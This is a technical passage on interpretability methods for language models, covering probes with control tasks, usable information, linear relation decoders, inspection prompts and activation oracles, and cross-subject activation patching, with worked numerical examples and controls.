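Others have criticized the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the task quite unlike language, because the best solver memorizes the labels and guesses the most frequent one for unfamiliar words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a prompted language model reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task. It would rank worst among the probes compared if judged by selectivity, but it ranked best on the study's other tests. The study questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

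Control accuracy also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the state. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer. A drop in selectivity from one layer to another may therefore mean only that the subject has become easier to identify.

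A shuffle can be designed to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell states that restore the right answer when patched from states that don't. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The equivalent for a probe of languages would be to shuffle the labels only among countries on the same continent.

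### Usable information

Accuracy counts only the probe's first choice. Measuring information in bits also accounts for the probe's confidence and lets researchers subtract what the subject's name already reveals.

Ordinary information theory doesn't help here. The embedding of "France" already determines the capital for anyone who knows geography, so in Shannon's sense it contains as much information about Paris as any later state that the model computes from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the same point about encrypted messages, which in theory reveal an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. They define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

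$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(y \mid h)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

The first quantity is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the best permitted predictor is given the state. The second is how much the state reduced that uncertainty. Unlike Shannon's measure, usable information can grow through computation, and it should grow as a model's layers turn a country's name into the country's attributes.

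Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, add a baseline $B$, for which the subject's embedding is a natural choice. One probe receives only the baseline, and another receives the baseline and the state together:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

Suppose four languages are equally common among the training countries, and a researcher tests the probes on four held-out countries. The table gives the probability that each probe assigns to the right language.

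| Held-out country | Right language | No input | Embedding | Embedding and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | German | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Senegal | French | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mexico | Spanish | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average of $-\log_2 p$ | | 2.00 bits | 1.50 bits | 0.41 bits |

The embedding and the state together provide $2.00 - 0.41 = 1.59$ bits. The embedding alone provides 0.50 bits, so the state adds 1.09 bits. A real estimate would need many more countries.

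Giving the second probe both the baseline embedding and the hidden state is better than training one probe on each and subtracting the scores. By subtracting, Hewitt and colleagues found 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in ELMo's first layer and 0.16 in its second. When the second probe also received the baseline, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's apparent deficit relative to the first was information that the embedding already had.

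*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) also scores probes in bits, but it includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so the score penalizes a probe for memorizing a long list of facts.

With any of these measures, the choice of probe still determines what information is tested for. A probe trained on languages tests for a language, even in a state from a prompt about capitals. If it finds French, then French is accessible from the state, but the model may not have selected French or have any use for it. In *Slot Machines* (2026), for example, patching a position from which a probe should be able to decode a character's trait had almost no effect on the model's answer.

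### A linear map for each relation

A decoder that outputs any word in the vocabulary can be tested on held-out capitals. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, construct one for each relation. Their map takes the subject-token state $s$ at a middle layer and estimates the state $o$ that the model will have at the end of the prompt after its last layer:

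$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

They derive $W_r$ from the model instead of training it. On a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", they compute the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each coordinate of $o$ would change if each coordinate of $s$ changed slightly. $W_r$ is the average Jacobian over eight examples of the relation, $b_r$ is the average remainder, and $\beta$ corrects the scale. The unembedding matrix then turns the estimate of $o$ into a word. A map built from examples of eight countries can output the capital of a ninth.

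Hernandez and colleagues call a linear map faithful when its top word matches the model's. On facts that GPT-J knows, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly. Faithfulness was much lower when they applied the maps to the subjects' embeddings. The maps therefore depend on what the early layers add to the subject, and don't perform the recall on their own.

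They also applied the maps to cases where the model states a falsehood. Some prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. Others stated the falsehood once and added the instruction "Repeat exactly". There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that GPT-J gets right without the distraction.

| Prompt | Source of the ranking | Right answer first | Right answer in top three |
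|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | Model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood | Linear map | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | Model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat | Linear map | 63% | 78% |

This is good evidence that a state can make the right answer accessible while the model gives a wrong one. But the map decodes the state at the last mention of "England", while the model predicts "Oslo" from the final token, so the result doesn't show that London ever reached the final-token state. The errors are also unusual, because the prompts included a falsehood that the model could copy. When a model names the wrong capital without such prompting, its state for the country may make the right answer less accessible.

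In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) help to explain when these maps succeed. They found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, where a map for capitals matched the model 87.5% of the time and a map for people's fathers 7.5%. They scored each map on all the subjects of its relation, including the eight they had built it from, so these figures are somewhat inflated. They then built a decoder from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", which names no relation, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answers. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The maps seem to work best for attributes that are prominent in the subject's state before anyone asks for them.

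The exceptions were cases with few possible answers. A map can be faithful about the gender of a name or the continent of a landmark even if the answer isn't prominent in the state. For people's universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well without identifying any university.

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, and concluded that the maps extract coarse properties that recur across relations. A map for capitals might then return whichever city is most closely associated with a country. Such a map would still return Paris for France and London for the UK, so distinguishing it from one that extracts capitals requires a case like Canberra, which is smaller and less well known than Sydney.

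### How an inspection prompt works

An inspection prompt makes a language model put a hidden state into words. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the general procedure:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and record the state at one position after a chosen layer, the source layer.
2. Convert the state if the decoding model is a different one. Within one model, the state usually stays as it is.
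3. Run the decoding model on the inspection prompt up to a chosen layer, the target layer.
4. Overwrite the state at a placeholder token with the recorded state, and let the model go on to generate text.

This is ordinary activation patching with a recipient prompt designed to reveal what the state contains. The lenses are a special case in which the state goes straight to the last layer.

Some inspection prompts are designed to make the model repeat the state's content. They give examples of repetition, such as "dog → dog; seven → seven; ?", and the recorded state replaces the question mark. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such a prompt to predict a model's next token from its middle layers. In four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method was more accurate than the logit lens and their version of the tuned lens from layer 10 upward, but no better than the logit lens in earlier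 layers.

Other inspection prompts are meant to elicit an attribute. In "The largest city in x", the researcher replaces the state at "x" with the state for "United States" and checks whether the model writes "New York City".

Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, suggest starting with the same source and target layer and putting the placeholder late in the prompt. If the patch goes in at a high target layer, the placeholder's states from lower layers are still in the run, and later tokens can attend to them. The output may then be partly about the placeholder itself, the letter x.

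### Comparison with probes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared attribute prompts with linear probes on GPT-J. They took the hidden state at the subject's last token in Wikipedia sentences that mention the subject, and kept only facts that GPT-J can state when asked. The prompts were significantly more accurate on six of twelve tasks, and the probes on one. The table shows five of the tasks, with accuracy averaged over source layers.

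| Task | Linear probe | Inspection prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Food's country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Object's category | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The scoring favored the inspection prompts. A prompt counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens for any target layer, which in GPT-J allows 28 attempts, while the probe made a single prediction. The probe also had little training data, since half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and it could only predict answers that occurred in that data. Few companies share a CEO, so we would expect a score near zero on the company-CEO task if the test companies were not in the probe's training data.

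The extra attempts seem to raise the success rate substantially. In Li and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, inspection prompts produced an athlete's sport 73% of the time, averaged over fifteen source layers, when a correct answer at any target layer counted. With one source layer and one target layer, the rate was 16%.

### How the decoding model adds the fact

The prompt "The capital of x is" can itself trigger recall, which is a more serious problem than scoring. If the patched state conveys only "France", the layers above the patch can add the attributes of France, extract Paris and output it, just as they would if the prompt had named the country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the patch can add information, so a correct output doesn't guarantee that all of its information came from the patched state. They also kept only facts that GPT-J knows, so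 the decoding model could supply every answer itself.

One of their examples shows how easily this could happen. They recorded the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B and patched it into a prompt that asks for a description. With states from the first two layers, the model described Wales. With the state from layer 6, it described Diana and gave the years of her birth and death. The state may have contained those years, but it only needed to identify her for the model to recall them.

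In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained a single input vector that prompts a model to write out the name from which a state came. Given only the state at the name's last token, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences. A decoding model can therefore often recover the subject's name and draw on all the information about the subject stored in its own weights.

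### Tests against the input text

Li and colleagues tested whether inspection reveals anything that the donor's text does not. Using six of the relations from earlier evaluations of such methods, they compared inspection prompts with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the decoding model to answer questions about the donor's states at all positions. They also tested the decoding model with only the donor's text and the question, without any states. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 38% for inspection prompts, 64% for LIT and 64% for text alone. With Ministral 8B, it was 27%, 61% and 68%. High accuracy on these relations therefore doesn't require information about the donor's processing beyond its text.

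They then used facts that the decoding model could not know. They invented people and their attributes, then trained the donor model, but not the decoding model, on biographies of these people. The donor model learned the facts, but inspection prompts and LIT both scored zero on all six attributes. This result is hard to interpret because the states may not have contained the attributes, or the decoding model may have been unable to turn a single vector into a word it had never seen.

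A version with ordinary foods, sports and countries, assigned to people at random, avoids the problem of unfamiliar words. LIT did not exceed 8% on any attribute. Inspection prompts reached 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but the researchers attribute this to scoring that allows many attempts when there are few possible answers.

The reverse test shows most clearly that a decoding model can supply facts itself. Li and colleagues trained the decoding model on the invented people and took the states from a donor model that knew nothing about them, so any accuracy above guessing would have to come from the decoding model. Inspection prompts scored between 24% and 50%, and LIT between 12% and 45%. Guessing accounts for part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But accuracy was no higher when the donor model also knew the facts. Inspection prompts averaged 35%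 when both models knew them and 37% when only the decoding model did, and LIT averaged 24% and 27%.

Recent work has tried to build better decoders and stricter tests. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested such models on information absent from the donor's text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues still report that oracles hallucinate and are hard to evaluate because they can reconstruct the donor's text.

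A more demanding test uses a model fine-tuned to know a secret word that it never outputs. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used this test to find out when an oracle's answer can be trusted. When the possible answers were known in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. For free text, the best method was to sample twenty answers and measure how much they agreed. Agreement is less reassuring when the answer is an ordinary fact, because an oracle that recalls Paris from "France" will do so every time.

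*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) withholds the question from the decoder, so nothing prompts the decoder to recall a capital when it turns the state into text. If the text contains only "France", the researcher can also see that the capital came from somewhere other than the state.

### Controls for a patched answer

The earlier donor prompt made the model say "Paris" instead of "Lyon". Suppose we patch the donor's final-token state into an inspection prompt that asks for a capital, and the model outputs "Paris". Several controls can help determine whether the state contained Paris.

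The simplest control is to replace the placeholder with the subject's name as text. If "The capital of France is" also produces Paris, the patched state may have contributed no more than the name. The informative facts are those the typed prompt gets wrong. Suppose the typed prompt gives the right capital for 90 of 100 countries, and the patched prompt for 88. These totals are little evidence either way, but if the patched prompt is right for eight of the ten countries on which the typed prompt fails, the states probably contain more than the countries' names. A researcher can look for more facts that the typed prompt gets wrong by choosing a wording on which the model often errs.

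Another control is to use an inspection prompt about an attribute that the donor prompt didn't request. If the decoding model can name that attribute, the state still conveys the subject, and the decoding model could have recalled the requested attribute too. The donor prompt should request an attribute that many subjects share, such as France's currency, and the inspection prompt should request one that identifies the subject, such as its capital. A state that contained only the euro would not lead the decoding model to Paris rather than Madrid or Rome. Reversing the prompts would weaken the control, because a state that contained only Paris would also lead the decoding model to the euro. If the decoding model fails to name Paris but a prompt about currency yields the euro, the state probably contained the euro itself. If both prompts succeed, the state may contain France alone or both France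 and the euro, and this control can't distinguish between them.

Using a decoding model that doesn't know the fact would remove the confound, but this is difficult in practice because different models represent things differently. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's states, its accuracy on currencies was 0%, compared with 79% when Llama decoded its own. A copy of the donor model from before it learned the fact is more suitable, and Li and colleagues used one in their experiment with invented people. For facts that the donor model learned in its original training, no such copy is available unless the developer has kept earlier versions.

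A researcher can also limit how much the decoding model can compute by patching at a high target layer, which leaves fewer layers to look up the capital. Another option could be what Hochman and colleagues call a lock, which copies a subject's state at one layer into all the layers above it. They use it to find the layer after which the subject needs no further processing. Locking the placeholder's state would stop the MLPs at that position from adding Paris to a state that held only France, but later positions could still compute the capital.

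Using the same decoder to compare groups of prompts can help even when none of these controls is available. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied two-step questions, such as one about the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship. They applied inspection prompts to the final-token states of Llama 3 8B. When the model answered correctly, they found the final answer in 56.5% of cases. They found it in only 22.7% of cases in one group of failures, where the model could recall both facts and use the second in other questions.

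The decoding model might have supplied some of these answers from the country. But Yao and colleagues found the intermediate entity, here the country, almost as often in the failures (59.8%) as in the successes (67.8%). A decoding model that inferred the capital from the country alone should have output the capital at similar rates in both groups. It did not, which suggests that the states differed, although neither percentage shows how often a state contained the answer.

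### When inspection finds nothing

A hidden state may contain the answer even when an inspection prompt fails to recover it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in a state from whether an oracle can put it into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts.

In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared three methods of testing whether hidden states contain an object's name. Three small language models read descriptions of 200 objects that didn't name them, and each method was applied to the resulting states. The inspection prompt was scored by ranking the right name against ten others of similar length and familiarity, so that a common word couldn't win just because it was common. It stayed near chance. But patching detected information about the names, as did a measure of similarity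 between these states and states from the names themselves.

Part of this disagreement may arise because the inspection prompt received only a single position. Patching was also weak when it copied a single position halfway through the model, and it worked best when it copied the states of the whole description. However, the similarity measure found information about the name in the position the inspection prompt received, so the inspection prompt probably missed it.

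## How does a transplant from another subject tell copying from repair?

A cross-subject transplant doesn't need a decoder, which can miss an answer that a state contains or supply one that the state doesn't contain. The donor prompt is about a different subject from the recipient's, so the donor's answer and the recipient's correct answer are different words. The output therefore shows whether the patch copied the donor's answer or repaired the recipient's. He and Wu used the same method to distinguish relay from recombination in their small models.

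Suppose again that a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon", and that it correctly completes "Japan is governed from the city of" with "Tokyo". A researcher copies the final-token state of the Japan prompt into the France prompt. If the state carries a finished answer, the model should output "Tokyo". If it carries only a well-formed request for a capital, the model should be able to output "Paris", because the prompt is still about France.

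### The protocol

1. Collect recipient prompts that the model completes wrongly, about facts that it states correctly in some other wording.
2. For each recipient, choose donor prompts about other subjects that the model completes correctly.
3. Fix the layer and the position of the patch, here the final token of both prompts.
4. Run the recipient with the patch and take the model's most probable continuation.
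5. Classify the output as the donor's answer, the recipient's correct answer, the recipient's old error, or something else.

The other wording in step 1 matters because a patch can't repair recall of a fact the model never learned. If the recipients involved such facts, the test could detect only copying.

The researcher should choose the layer on one set of prompts and test it on another. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, studied arithmetic problems that a model solves on its own but gets wrong when the prompt also contains a misleading riddle or mislabeled examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying a state from the undisturbed run into the riddle run restored the right answer in 60% of 30 problems at the best layer. With the same layer and 100 problems, the figure was 47%. The 60% figure was probably inflated because Tai picked the layer that did best on those 30 problems.

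Checking whether a patch changes the model's top answer is a stricter test than measuring how much more probable the donor's answer became. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) copied attention-head activations from prompts that ask Qwen to add clock times into prompts that ask it to subtract them. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the donor prompt asked for the same operation as the recipient. Quirke concludes that the patch moved the general context of the prompt rather than the operation, and counts a transfer only if the top answer changes. The leading head had looked decisive within a single prompt, where restoring its activation undid 82% of the damage from switching the heads off.

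With $n$ transplants at one layer, the two rates are

$$\text{donor-answer rate} = \frac{n_{\text{donor}}}{n}, \qquad \text{recipient-answer rate} = \frac{n_{\text{recipient}}}{n}$$

where $n_{\text{donor}}$ and $n_{\text{recipient}}$ count the outputs that match the donor's answer and the recipient's correct answer.

### What each outcome means

If a patch at the final token produces the donor's answer, that indicates copying. The patch leaves the state at "France" unchanged, so nothing in the recipient's prompt favors Tokyo, and the answer must have come from the patched state. That state may have contained "Tokyo" itself, or only Japan and the request, from which the remaining layers computed the city. In either case, the answer did not come from the recipient's own subject, so the patch did not repair the recipient's recall. This reasoning fails at the subject token, where a patch replaces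 the recipient's subject with the donor's.

If the recipient answers correctly after the patch, the patch helped without containing that answer. There is no particular reason for a state from a prompt about Japan to carry Paris, so the recipient's layers must have found it from France. However, as with the lenses, a request for a capital with no country specified may favor a famous one such as Paris. The result is more convincing when the same donor produces a different correct answer in each recipient.

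In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) restored correct answers by transplanting a state from another story. They gave Pythia-12b short stories and asked for the city where each one takes place. Accuracy was only 15.5% when they added a distraction, a Russian sentence naming another city, repeated seven times. They then copied one final-token state, from a single story without a distraction, into all of these prompts. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, although the city in the donor's story was never a possible answer in the others. One state can't contain the right city for every story, so the model must have found each city in the recipient's own text. This shows that a transplant can repair how the model reads a prompt, but it doesn't show that a transplant can repair recall from the weights, because the answers were in the prompts.

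Any other result is inconclusive. If the model still outputs "Lyon", the patch may have been too weak, or the fault may be in the state at "France". If it outputs "Osaka" or "located", the patch changed the computation without producing either answer.

If a state from another subject fails to restore the right answer, that does not rule out leakage, because a state that carried its own subject's answer would fail too. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled many continuations of the same prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B and copied states from correct runs into false ones, which corrected 33.3% of 24 trials. States from correct runs on different prompts corrected only 12.5%, close to the 10.4% of runs that came out right when Akarlar sampled again. Akarlar concludes that the effect is specific to the prompt.

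Leakage would produce the same pattern. A state that carries the answer to its own prompt will correct an error on that prompt but supply a wrong answer on another. Leakage is a serious possibility here because Akarlar patched after the first generated token, when the correct run may already have begun to write its answer. Counting how often the patched run produced the donor's answer would have helped show whether leakage was the cause.

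*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of prompts that override a word's usual meaning, leaves the same question open. Patches from the same item restored the model's preference for the right answer almost fully or more than fully, while patches from other items weakened it on average. But the score compares only the recipient's own right and wrong answers, so it would not show whether the model had switched to the donor's answer.

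### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs 200 transplants at each of two layers, with a different recipient each time. The numbers are invented.

| Layer | Donor's answer | Recipient's correct answer | Old error or other | Donor-answer rate | Recipient-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 150 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 120 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

For a rate $\hat p$, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

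$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The interval is about 0.53 to 0.67 for the 120 donor answers at layer 24, and 0.69 to 0.80 for the 150 correct answers at layer 14. The difference between the layers is therefore far too large to be due to chance.

At layer 24, most states supply their own answer, so if a state from another prompt about France corrects "Lyon" at this layer, leakage is the more likely explanation. At layer 14, the patch usually restores the right answer without carrying it, so repair is more likely. Both conclusions assume that states from prompts about France and Japan carry their answers in the same way. That assumption is reasonable if the prompts are worded the same way and the model answers them equally well, but the transplant doesn't test it.

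It helps to run same-subject donors on the same recipients. If they correct 170 errors at layer 24 and other donors correct 30, about 140 corrections depend on something specific to the recipient's subject, which could be its answer or its identity. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses a similar comparison, with donor prompts that follow the recipient's abstract pattern but contain different tokens. The researchers credit the patched components only if the matched donor restores more than the donor with different tokens. To test for leakage, the correction that remains after the tokens change is more useful than the matched donor's excess, because the excess might come from a copied answer and the remaining correction can't.

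The researcher should keep the 50 inconclusive transplants in the denominator. Without them, the donor's answer would account for 80% of the outputs at layer 24, which would hide that a quarter of the patches produced neither answer.

The intervals also assume the transplants are independent. Suppose the 200 transplants used 20 recipients with ten donors each, and the outcome depended only on the recipient. There would then be 20 independent observations, and the interval around 0.60 would run from 0.39 to 0.78. Resampling whole recipients instead of single transplants accounts for this dependence.

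### Changing the relation as well

In these examples, both prompts use the relation "capital of", so an output of "Paris" doesn't show whether the relation came from the donor or the recipient. A both-change transplant distinguishes these possibilities because the donor differs from the recipient in both subject and relation. For example, if the donor is "The official language of Japan is" and the recipient is "The capital of France is", each combination of subject and relation has a different answer.

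| Output | Subject | Relation | Implication at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | Capital | The recipient used its own subject and its own request |
| French | France | Language | The patched state carried the donor's request, and the recipient supplied the country |
| Japanese | Japan | Language | The patched state supplied the donor's answer |
| Tokyo | Japan | Capital | The patched state carried Japan, and the recipient supplied the request |

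How to interpret "Paris" depends on the recipient's output before the patch. If it was already "Paris", the patch changed nothing. If it was "Lyon", the patch repaired recall without supplying the answer or a request for a capital, which suggests that it restored a general condition for recall. An output of "French" shows what the state carries but doesn't correct the recipient's error, since the correct answer is a capital. A both-change transplant therefore supplements the simpler test rather than replacing it.

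Agarwal used this design and sorted the outputs into "Paris", "French", "Japanese" and a mixed class. "Tokyo" had no class of its own, so the results don't measure how often a state carried the donor's subject without the donor's request. In a related analysis of the same kind of transplant, Agarwal used the layer where the donor's request transferred best in each of four models. There, 79% to 86% of outputs applied that request to the recipient's subject, and at most 11% were the donor's answer.

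Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, measured all four combinations of word and language in a translation task. One of their donor prompts asks Llama 2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the recipient prompt asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Depending on the layer patched, the most likely output was "lemon" in Chinese, "lemon" in Italian or "book" in Italian. "Book" in Chinese, which corresponds to "Tokyo", was not the most likely output at any layer. It was the most likely output in another of their experiments, which patched the position of the word to be translated, much as a subject-token patch would.

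Variengien and Winsor scored three of the four combinations, leaving out the one that corresponds to "Tokyo". They tested 106 model-task pairs, mostly with tasks in which the answer appears in the prompt. In 98 of them, patching at some layer gave the answer to the donor's request, applied to the recipient's text, at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. This makes it plausible that final-token states often carry a request separately from its answer, but the result covers only prompts that the models could already answer.

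### Choosing the facts

A both-change transplant needs facts in which every relation applies to every subject, and many existing datasets don't meet this condition. Variengien and Winsor could not use CounterFact, a common dataset for factual recall, because many of its relations fit only some of its subjects (a famous person has no capital city, for example). They instead built two datasets, with three questions about each of 94 countries and 243 well-known people, and kept only subjects for which GPT-2 answered all three.

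The four possible answers must also be different words. If the donor's request is for the language of Austria and the recipient's is for the capital of Germany, "German" is both the donor's answer and the answer to the donor's request when applied to Germany, so a researcher who saw it could not tell copying from repair.

As with the lenses, the answers must also differ in their first token. Dumas and colleagues enforced this rule for all the words they tracked. They also accepted synonyms, such as "magasin" and "boutique" for a shop.

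The donor's answer must differ from the wrong answer the recipient gave before the patch. If a model wrongly gives Rome as the capital of France, a donor about Italy's capital is useless, because an answer of "Rome" after the patch could mean that the patch supplied the donor's answer or that it had no effect.

When a relation has few possible answers, copying can be mistaken for repair even in a large sample. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics, where the only choices are plus and minus. The researchers copied the average state from correct runs into failing runs, and at one layer of a Llama model the patch flipped the sign in 27 of 189 cases. When they matched the donors on sign, the patch fixed only 8, so the original effect had largely reflected which answers the donors had.

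*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), a study of how models remember sounds over several turns of conversation, by design uses donors from the same class as the failed recipient, so the donor's answer is also the recipient's correct answer. Such a patch can show that a state from a successful run helps, but it can't distinguish copying from repair, because both would give the same output.

### Basic controls

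The simplest control is the self-patch, which copies a recipient's state into the same place in the same prompt, so the output should not change. In Agarwal's both-change experiment, self-patches preserved the original answer at least 99.2% of the time.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a coding error that shows why this check matters. The code copied nearly final states into every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B, so patches from correct runs seemed to restore the right answer completely at every layer, including the earliest, where the model has not yet computed the answer. A self-patch that checked only the output word might have missed the error, since a nearly final state from the same run would probably lead to the same word. Comparing all the logits is safer, as they should match the unpatched run's apart from rounding.

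A norm-matched random vector has the same length as the donor's state but a random direction. Patching it in tests whether any large disturbance would have corrected the error. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, such vectors restored nothing, but they sometimes do restore the right answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied states from step-by-step solutions of arithmetic problems into runs that had to answer immediately. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors, 20.7% of those patches still led to the right answer. Some of these recipients may have been right without any patch, since Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered immediately.

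Tai's recipients all failed without a patch, yet random vectors did even better there. On the riddle prompts, random vectors restored the right answer in 42% of cases in Qwen, compared with 40% for states from the undisturbed run on the same problem. In Llama 3 8B, random vectors restored it in 42.3% of cases and the undisturbed run's states in 45%. The undisturbed run's states had a clear advantage only on Llama's prompts with mislabeled examples, at 70% to 52%. The patch may therefore have worked on the riddle prompts by removing whatever caused the model's error. The recipient still computed its own answer, so this counts as repair, but it is not evidence that the donor's state contained a request or anything else that the recipient lacked.

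The recipient-answer rate with random vectors is therefore the baseline. If random vectors corrected 28 of the 200 recipients at each layer in the worked example, we could learn nothing about the donors' states from the 30 corrections at layer 24, but the 150 at layer 14 would still be far above the baseline.

A random vector is also unlike any state the model normally produces. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise to the input of GPT-2 small largely stopped an early attention head from detecting repeated names, as it normally does. A state from an unrelated but natural prompt is a useful second control. Agarwal found that states from unrelated prompts made the model apply the tested request to the recipient's subject in at most 3% of cases, although in late layers they replaced the recipient's answer more than 90% of the time.

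Finally, each recipient should receive several donors, because a single donor may have an unusually common answer or an unusually strong state. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* used ten donors for each item in one of its controls. Tai tried one fixed donor on 31 of Qwen's riddle problems. It restored 17 answers, compared with 19 for donors from the same problem and 12 for random vectors. With so few problems, the difference between 17 and 12 could be chance. Using several donors also shows whether the output changes with the donor. If ten donors about ten countries make the France prompt yield ten different capitals, the patch is copying. If nearly all of them yield Paris, and random vectors don't, the recipient is computing the answer itself, helped by something the donors share.

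## At what depth does the final-token state begin to carry the answer?

Repeating a cross-subject transplant at every layer shows where the final-token state begins to carry the finished answer. If a patch at an earlier layer corrects an error, it has probably repaired part of the model's computation. From that layer onward, a correction probably comes from the answer contained in the patched state.

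### Three ranges of layers

Variengien and Winsor ran this series in 18 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. Each of their 15 tasks combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as to name the city where the story takes place. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. For each combination, they drew 100 random pairs of prompts and copied the final-token state from one prompt to the other, one layer at a time.

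Pythia-2.8B shows the typical pattern on questions about stories. With patches before layer 13, the model still answered the recipient's question about the recipient's story. With patches at layers 15 and 16, it answered the donor's question about the recipient's story with its normal accuracy. With patches after layer 27, it gave the donor's answer with more than 80% of the probability it normally gives a correct one. The change at layer 15 was abrupt, and Variengien and Winsor suggest that the model interprets the question over several layers at the question's tokens before attention moves the result to the last position.

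In 98 of the 106 combinations, the model applied the donor's request to the recipient's text more than 70% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best layer for each combination, chosen on the same data. Random pairs also sometimes contain the same question, and then the answer the recipient would give without patching counts as a success. With three equally common questions, this would happen in a third of the pairs, so the floor would be about 33% rather than zero. The researchers' accuracy measure corrects for these same-question pairs, and in Pythia-2.8B it shows the same three ranges.

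Variengien and Winsor also checked whether the upper layers work normally after such a patch. The donors asked for the main character's name and the recipients asked for the season. After a patch at layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, the name from the recipient's story had an average probability of 0.69 and the season had almost none. They then compared the contributions of individual components with those in a prompt that asked for the name in the same story. On average, the attention heads contributed 11% less after the patch and the MLPs 5% more. The upper layers therefore seem to search the recipient's text much as they would if the prompt contained the donor's question, which is necessary for repair.

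### When the answer is not in the prompt

In most of these tasks the answer is in the prompt, but in factual recall it has to come from the model's weights. Variengien and Winsor tested facts about countries and well-known people, treating the subject as the context and the relation as the request. The middle-layer effect appeared here too. In Llama 2 70B it peaked at layer 42 of 80, the same layer as for translation and for completing a repeated pattern. The weak results came from pattern completion in large models, where the researchers suspect that the model reads the request and finds the answer in overlapping layers.

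However, these facts are not ideal for detecting copying, because the questions about people concern gender, continent and nationality, and two people chosen at random often share at least one of these. Some apparent transfers of a request could therefore be copied answers.

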